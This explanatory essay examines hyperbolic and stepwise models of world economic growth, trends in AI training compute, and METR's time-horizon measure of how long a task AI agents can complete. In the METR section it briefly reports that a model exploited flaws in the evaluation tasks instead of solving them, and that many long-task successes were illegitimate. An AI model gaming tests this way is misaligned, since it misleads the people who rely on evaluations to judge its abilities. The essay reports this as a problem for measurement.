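In Kremer's data, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. That implies a numerator of about 191 billion for the hyperbola, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 formula. Both fits rely on historians' guesses about the same past, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, which is more informative because a curve fitted to the world total can't show differences between societies. Societies with more land, and hence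 more people at the start, had faster technological change and population growth.

The hyperbola doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. If the research equation becomes $dA/dt = g p A^{\varphi}$, where a lower $\varphi$ means that past discoveries help less with new ones, the population growth rate is proportional to

$$p^{\,1-(1-\alpha)(1-\varphi)}.$$

With $\varphi = 1$, this is the original model. With $\varphi = 0$ and $\alpha = 2/3$, the growth rate rises with the two-thirds power of population. Growth is then slower, but population still reaches infinity at a finite date.

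The loop broke at the second step. Once technology improved faster than people could multiply, income per person began to rise. In richer societies, women's time is worth more, children cost more to educate, and families have fewer children, so more technology no longer brings more people. If $p$ is constant, the research equation gives only exponential growth in technology when $\varphi = 1$, and slower growth when $\varphi$ is lower. Kremer's full model produces this slowdown without a famine or an environmental collapse, but he built it 25 years after population growth had peaked, so it explains the slowdown only in retrospect.

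### From people to output

Population was a good stand-in for the size of the economy while most people lived near subsistence. Once incomes rose, output kept growing quickly even as population growth slowed. Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, therefore modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, his series runs from $1.6 billion (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion.

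A smooth hyperbola cannot represent setbacks such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome. Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that a bad century lowers the starting point for the next one, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it is 1 in $10^{69}$. These odds assume that the model has the right structure, which is in doubt.

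Roodman tested that too. For each date in the later part of his series, he fitted the model to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell among the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the nineteenth century grew faster than in most simulations. All four values since 1990 fell low in the simulated range. If the model fit well, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without such runs of high or low values.

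World output is well below the hyperbola that Roodman drew through his data. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, but it would have to grow about 11% a year from its 2019 level to reach the curve's $500 trillion in 2037. In 2046 the curve climbs from $30.7 quadrillion to $1.9 quintillion in eleven months, doubling about every eight weeks. That is nearly as steep as the near-vertical rise in the popular drawings, but the steep part is all extrapolation, and actual output had already fallen below the curve before that point.

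### A few separate accelerations

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few ordinary exponentials, each much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used a world output series that DeLong (1998) had constructed largely from population estimates, with newer figures for the earliest dates. His preferred fit has three exponential modes.

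| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry in Hanson's model reflects a very gradual changeover from farming, during which farming and industry helped each other grow. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But a closer fit is expected, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three.

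The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 144 from farming to industry, and another step of that size would bring it down to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast rate, but the precision depends on the choice of model. His simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. It gives a doubling time of 15 years for industry and between about 18 days and four years for the next mode. The timing is even less certain. Depending on the rule of thumb, the preferred model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

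Recent growth doesn't favour Hanson's fit either. He estimated that the world economy was then doubling about every 15 years and was heading towards doubling every 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### What the ancient figures can bear

To choose between one long acceleration and a few jumps, we need to know how fast the world grew before 1500, but almost nobody recorded population or output then. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced the sources of the existing estimates. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded of the newer archaeological datasets he examined were at least weakly in tension with a hyperbola. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution,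 but that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

A modest error in one of Kremer's estimates could account for the earlier acceleration. His table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth seems to have sped up from about 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, 36% higher, the two rates would be equal. If it was 50% higher, growth would have slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible. The 1960 formula, fitted to the estimates of its time, gives only 95 million for the year 1, a little over half of Kremer's figure.

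The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but argued that throwing out the bad data removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and also one of the main pieces against it, since growth between the years 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would suggest. After 1500, where the figures are better, growth rose fairly continuously. Christiano thought the extra parameters in a model with separate jumps needed justification.

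Roodman made a narrower objection in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output. Roodman estimates that it rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. With any power above zero, output still reaches infinity in a finite time. However, he was open to the idea that growth comes in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

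Garfinkel has the stronger argument about ancient history, because neither side can recover a growth rate from a population figure that might be wrong by half. The dispute matters less for the future than one might expect, since a hyperbola and a series of jumps can both allow another acceleration, and neither pattern shows what would cause it.

### Could AI close the loop again?

Open Philanthropy's study of explosive growth (world output growing by more than 30% a year) explains the slowdown much as Kremer does. From the late nineteenth century, more output no longer led to more workers, and technology and capital alone didn't provide increasing returns.

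If AI can do people's jobs, it could supply the missing link, because money can buy more AI workers. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) described this as converting money into researchers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI labour could restore the old feedback. In Kremer's equations, $p$ becomes the number of AI workers and $\bar{y}$ the cost of running one. Companies would add AI workers until another one no longer paid for itself, which has the same mathematical form as people multiplying until food runs short. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so it still produces a hyperbola.

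Roodman gives an example with small numbers. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Each generation, it adds to every input as many units as it has just produced. Each input first doubles to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The next generation adds 4 to each input, which makes 6, and output is 36. The generation after that produces 1,764. If technology never improves, the same rule gives outputs of only 1, 2, 4 and 8. The faster sequence requires labour to grow with output, as it did among Kremer's farmers but no longer does.

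Other economists expect bottlenecks: some necessary input that AI can't multiply, such as land, energy, or work that only people can do. Hanson's formula for combining two growth modes can also show how much this matters. Let $x$ be the work AI can do and $y$ everything else, with

$$Y = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}.$$

The power $a$ measures how well $x$ and $y$ can replace each other. Suppose both start at 1 and $x$ grows a thousandfold while $y$ stays the same.

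| Power $a$ | Where the value comes from | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Hanson's fit for hunting and farming | about 750 |
| 1 | AI work simply adds to the rest | about 500 |
| 0.094 | Hanson's fit for farming and industry | about 55 |
| −1 | A strong bottleneck, chosen as an example | just under 2 |

Hanson's two fitted values describe how whole economies replaced each other, so they can't be applied directly to AI and human work, but they show that past transitions differed enormously. The data series ends before any economy where AI does most jobs, so nobody can use it to estimate $a$ for such an economy.

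World population grew by about 0.04% a year before the year 1 and by 2% a year in the 1960s. The growth rate therefore rose fiftyfold, though we can't say whether it rose smoothly or in steps. This is a reply to sceptics who treat growth of a few percent a year as a law of nature because per-person growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years.

We can't use the historical record to predict how fast a new feedback loop would run. The old loop was limited by how fast people could raise children, while AI workers can multiply as fast as factories can make chips and utilities can power them. The research productivity of a medieval farmer is also weak evidence about $g$ for a machine. Roodman adds that new technology takes time to spread and that growth uses up natural resources. When he included resource depletion in one of his simulations, output took off and then collapsed.

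Anyone who watched only total world output would also see the change late, as with population after 1968. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubles every year and makes up 1% of the economy, it adds about one percentage point to world growth, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. A little over three years later, it is roughly a tenth of the economy and adds about ten points a year.

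## Growth in AI training compute and what it buys

An AI take-off would show up in world output only late, so recent charts track what companies put into AI instead. The best known appeared in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It shows how much computing goes into training a leading model, whatever the cost, whereas Kurzweil had plotted how much computing $1,000 buys.

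The chart in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* plots effective compute on a logarithmic scale against time. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the calculations raises it tenfold on the same hardware. The labels liken OpenAI's language models to people, with GPT-2 (2019) as a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. An AI researcher or engineer is further up the line. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would reach that level by 2027, and wrote that this only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

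### Three sources of growth

Aschenbrenner measures growth in training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 3.2. Training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as many calculations as training GPT-2 had four years earlier.

Better algorithms add another half. His longest record is from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given result fell by about that much each year from 2012 to 2021. The rate for text is similar. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computing needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

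The third source is better use of the trained model, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Language models used to answer maths problems with the first thing they produced. Letting a model write out its steps can help as much as a tenfold increase in compute. On a set of tasks from METR, which evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5% and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Better training, tools and supporting software then took the same base model to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought these gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute, but they were hard to convert into the same units, and he left them off the chart.

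In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in computing power and better algorithms together increased effective training compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess was that they would add about five more by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could then train an equally capable model in about a minute.

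### The forecasts two and a half years on

Training compute has kept up with Aschenbrenner's trend line, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six, which is faster than Aschenbrenner's figure of 3.2. The largest training run Epoch lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ calculations. That is between 12 and 60 times as many as GPT-4 took, depending on which estimate for GPT-4 is right. Aschenbrenner's line implied about 15 times as many by then.

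The evidence since then is thin, because the leading companies seldom disclose their training compute. OpenAI also broke the pattern by training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It used less because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. A chart of OpenAI's models by physical compute would therefore dip in 2025, even though their abilities kept improving.

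The forecast for data centres did very well. In a later essay, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips and to draw about a gigawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about half an order of magnitude a year. A large data centre doesn't imply an equally large training run, though, since some of the capacity may be rented out, as part of Colossus 2 is to tenants including Anthropic.

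Revenue has grown more slowly than he expected. He thought a leading company could be earning about $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $40 billion in August, triple what it was a year earlier. If it keeps tripling each year, it will pass $100 billion in about mid-2027, a year later than he expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May and growing faster.

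Aschenbrenner thought progress was most likely to stop because of a shortage of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a simple clean-up of the largest public web archive left only about 30 trillion. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He bet that companies would get around the shortage by using synthetic data and having models practice on problems. Companies did so, and both methods are now standard.

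His forecast for unhobbling has perhaps held up best. In 2024 he complained that models could not use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could not work on a project on their own for a day. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, came out that September. Epoch AI judged that, on some benchmarks, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Agents now use computers and work for hours on their own. Much of the progress since GPT-4 has therefore come from unhobbling, which his chart leaves out.

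Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest forecast to check. Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year is about threefold, and Gundlach and colleagues got the same figure from the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The published estimates it collects run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than leading, because a later model can learn from the output of an earlier one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the compute.

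These estimates vary so much partly because researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They take the improvement in models' test scores, subtract what extra compute would explain, and call the rest efficiency. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency growth of tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain. If any unexplained gain in ability counts as effective compute, the vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's chart already contains some of the ability that the chart is supposed to predict.

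### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The seven-month doubling and the efficiency estimate come from separate Epoch AI analyses.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency (best guess) | 10× | 4 months |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
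| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Growth factors multiply, so we have to use logarithms to find the share of each:

$$\frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 5} \approx 0.78.$$

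Rising budgets account for a little over three-quarters of the growth in training compute. The remaining factor of $5/3.5 \approx 1.43$ a year is close to the measured gain in chip performance per dollar, although the two figures cover different periods.

Growth in chip sales is split more evenly between spending and computing power per dollar. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the annual growth in computing power per dollar, leaves growth in spending of about 1.7-fold a year, or 57% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with the large cloud companies' capital spending, which has risen by about 70% a year. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically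 significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The growth rate of new computing power fell after 2023, whereas a double exponential requires it to rise. The law of accelerating returns attributes growth to better tools, but these account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute and two-fifths of the growth in chip sales. The rest comes from companies moving money into AI, which they can do only until they run short of it.

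Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Capital spending on AI worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

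The leading developers still have some room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If two companies together held 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, annual spending would have to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about the size of today's world output by 2034.

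Longer training runs will also stop contributing to growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips used in training has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of chips 1.41-fold. But a run of more than about nine months is a poor investment, because someone who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Companies would then have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

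If training budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, a tenfold increase in compute would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. The slowdown could be more gradual, because even with flat spending on chips, each year's purchases add to the stock, so total computing power could keep growing for years.

Algorithms may not make up the difference, since some of their gains depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ calculations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds at the much larger scales of real models, some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from a few old ones that become more effective as training runs grow. Smaller increases in compute would then bring smaller gains in efficiency too. The runs in the experiment used at most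 about $10^{18}$ calculations, some 500 million times fewer than Grok 4, so this is a very long extrapolation.

Aschenbrenner also expects a slowdown. He estimates that effective compute will grow by more than ten orders of magnitude this decade, followed by "a slow slog" from the early 2030s. By then, he thinks, companies will have reached the limit of what they can afford, switched entirely to specialized chips and found most of the easy improvements in algorithms. If this growth doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thinks AGI may be a long way off. By his own account, then, his straight line is the steep part of an S-curve that flattens around a particular date rather than at a particular level of ability.

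### What a millionfold increase buys

Exponential growth in an input need not produce exponential growth in the output. In Felten's chess example, exponentially better hardware and algorithms raised ratings only in a straight line. On the Princeton CITP blog, he also asked what would follow if designing better machines were like that. If a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence $I$, then

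$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \log I,$$

and after a long time $T$ its intelligence grows roughly like $T \log T$. Doubling the time then slightly more than doubles the result, and there is no explosion. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible, but he granted that nobody knows whether machine design has them.

Because chess ratings are logarithmic, language models provide a cleaner example. They learn by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers measure how little probability a model gave to the word that actually came. This error falls as a power of compute, a relation known as a scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, close to a figure that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, the error $L$ after training with compute $C$ is

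$$L = a\,C^{-0.05}.$$

Halving the error requires 1,048,576 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$). The table shows how much error remains after smaller increases, and how long each would take at the current growth rate of training compute or with better chips alone.

| Increase in compute | Error remaining | Years at 5× a year | Years at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 89% | 1.4 | 6 |
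| 1,000× | 71% | 4.3 | 17 |
| 100,000× | 56% | 7.2 | 29 |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 8.6 | 35 |

While compute grows by 400% a year, the error falls by less than 8% a year. The decline is still exponential, but slow. Better algorithms speed it up. The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it implies that enough compute could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error will always remain.

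Extra compute can make a large practical difference even when it lowers average error only slightly. By the same formula, the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 lowered the error by only 40–50%. Yet GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 wrote working programs and outscored most high-school students on their own exams.

Long tasks show how this can happen. Suppose a task has 500 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model fails at one step in 100. It completes the task 0.7% of the time. If its failure rate per step halves, it succeeds 8% of the time. Further halvings take it to 29%, 53% and 73%. Someone who watched only the completed tasks would see a model that was useless for years suddenly become useful, although its failure rate had fallen by the same factor each time. (The failure rate on a given kind of step isn't the same as the prediction error in the scaling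 law, and it can fall much faster.)

Scores on real tests have risen this way. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% of them. The researchers wrote that it would be impractical to get strong results through larger budgets and models alone. By the middle of 2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was above 90%. Scale, better training and more attempts at each problem all contributed to the improvement.

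Aschenbrenner argues that ability on such tests also follows smooth trends, and that finding them is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". For GPT-4, OpenAI plotted the average logarithm of the success rate on coding problems and found a consistent trend over six orders of magnitude of compute. In the 500-step example, too, the logarithm of the success rate roughly halves each time. A log-log graph can be very useful for predicting the next model's score. But if the forecaster picks the scale because it gives a straight line, the line is little evidence of how fast ability is growing in any sense that people care about.

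### From preschooler to AI researcher

The school-year labels also link compute to ability, but with less precise measurements. They are based partly on exam results and partly on what impressed people at the time. GPT-3 could do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy, which would be impressive in an elementary schooler. Aschenbrenner calls comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and says GPT-4's abilities were uneven.

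The order of the labels is reasonable, but nobody has measured the distances between them. A preschooler and a high-school senior are about 13 years apart, and GPT-2 and GPT-4 are about five orders of magnitude apart. Extending that scale by another five orders of magnitude in each direction would put a model below GPT-2 at about nine years before birth and a model above GPT-4 at about age 30, which could mean almost any level of skill. Aschenbrenner's labels switch from an age to an occupation after GPT-4. His claim that one more jump of the same size could lead from a high schooler to an AI researcher is a guess about how hard that job is, and the first three points on the chart can't confirm it.

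Results from 2025 and 2026 support him on the size of the jump. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which only a few hundred high-school students qualify each year, so "smart high schooler" no longer describes them. But the same results make a single label harder to apply. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A child's school year is a fair summary of many skills because children learn them in roughly the same order. AI systems don't, so a model could be well above an AI researcher's level in mathematics and below it in planning an experiment.

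Even with perfect labels, the chart would not show a near-vertical rise, because its line has the same slope below, at and above human level. If far-superhuman AI were another five orders of magnitude above the AI researcher, reaching it would take about five years at Aschenbrenner's rate, or about three at Epoch AI's figures of fivefold annual growth in compute and tenfold in efficiency. Reaching it in one year would require effective compute to grow 100,000-fold. Aschenbrenner does expect progress to speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, but he bases this on a separate argument about millions of automated researchers.

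## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Aschenbrenner had to label his chart with preschoolers and high schoolers because its axis measured compute. In 2025 METR published a chart with ability on the vertical axis, measured in human working time. Each point is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The points rise in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, from two seconds in 2019 to roughly two working days in 2026. Since its publication, it has been the most cited curve of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

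### How METR gets a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks that a program can score, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

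METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

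AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools) then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

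The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the odds of success are four to one. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, then $5^\beta = 4$ and $\beta$ is about 0.86, which makes the 99% horizon about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. That figure depends heavily on the formula. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a simpler curve, on which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. That curve would put the 99% horizon at about 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

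A 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on its own, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

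The unit also depends on which people METR times. METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer ten hours might take someone who knows the code between half an hour and two hours.

### Seven months, then four

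METR published the first version of the chart in March 2025, and Kwa and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3 to their paper. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026 METR expanded its set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but since 2023 it was 131 days (a little over four months), with a range of 107 to 161. Since 2024 it was 89 days. Some of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

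Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) |
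| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half requires failures on long tasks, and the best models have few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of those lengths are also guesses. In the January version, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

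Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she had raised her prediction to more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Earlier models cheated too. A METR report published in May found that at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

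As of early October, METR's data file had no time horizon for any leading model newer than Mythos Preview. METR updated the chart on 20 November, with some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues by saying that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

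### How solid is the slope?

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR assumes, every horizon doubles, and on a logarithmic axis the line moves up without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

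An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, for example, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Improvement can also be uneven when the slope is steady. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though elsewhere METR's assumption is roughly right. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their version was better than METR's at predicting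 results held back from the fitting.

Models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the growth in those two years therefore took less improvement than it seems to on the chart. But the easy stretch can't explain the following year's growth, from one hour to about twelve, because all of it was above that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

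### Which curve fits

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't try fitting an S-curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing. Most reasoning models came out after that comparison.

A year later, Epoch AI tested eight curves on more data. It fitted each curve to the early observations, used the curve to predict the next six months, and measured the error. Then it added one more observation and repeated this. A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, but it does better in this test only if it also predicts better. Epoch AI also removed observations in turn to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

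It applied the test to four measures:

- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single scale;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without access to outside tools.

Except on WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. For task length, the lines are fitted to the logarithm, so the steeper line means that exponential growth became faster. The growth rate changed once, much as the rate of decline in computing costs did around 1944, and has been constant since.

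Several curves that accelerate in other ways did nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't rule out a growth rate that keeps rising. (Epoch AI's hyperbola is more extreme than the one METR rejected, because Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the horizon, while METR used the horizon itself.) The split into two lines is supported by having a plausible cause, but several things changed within a few months when reasoning models appeared. Companies trained models more by trial and error and let them use more computing power on each answer. For a while, a one-off jump from adopting these methods would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

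WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. This may be because companies have not trained their models much for the benchmark's unusual restrictions. However, the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change in pace could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that sped up rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct answers, and companies have concentrated on this kind of training. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up, and the weak results on judgment in METR's November update support this caution.

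### Seven more doublings

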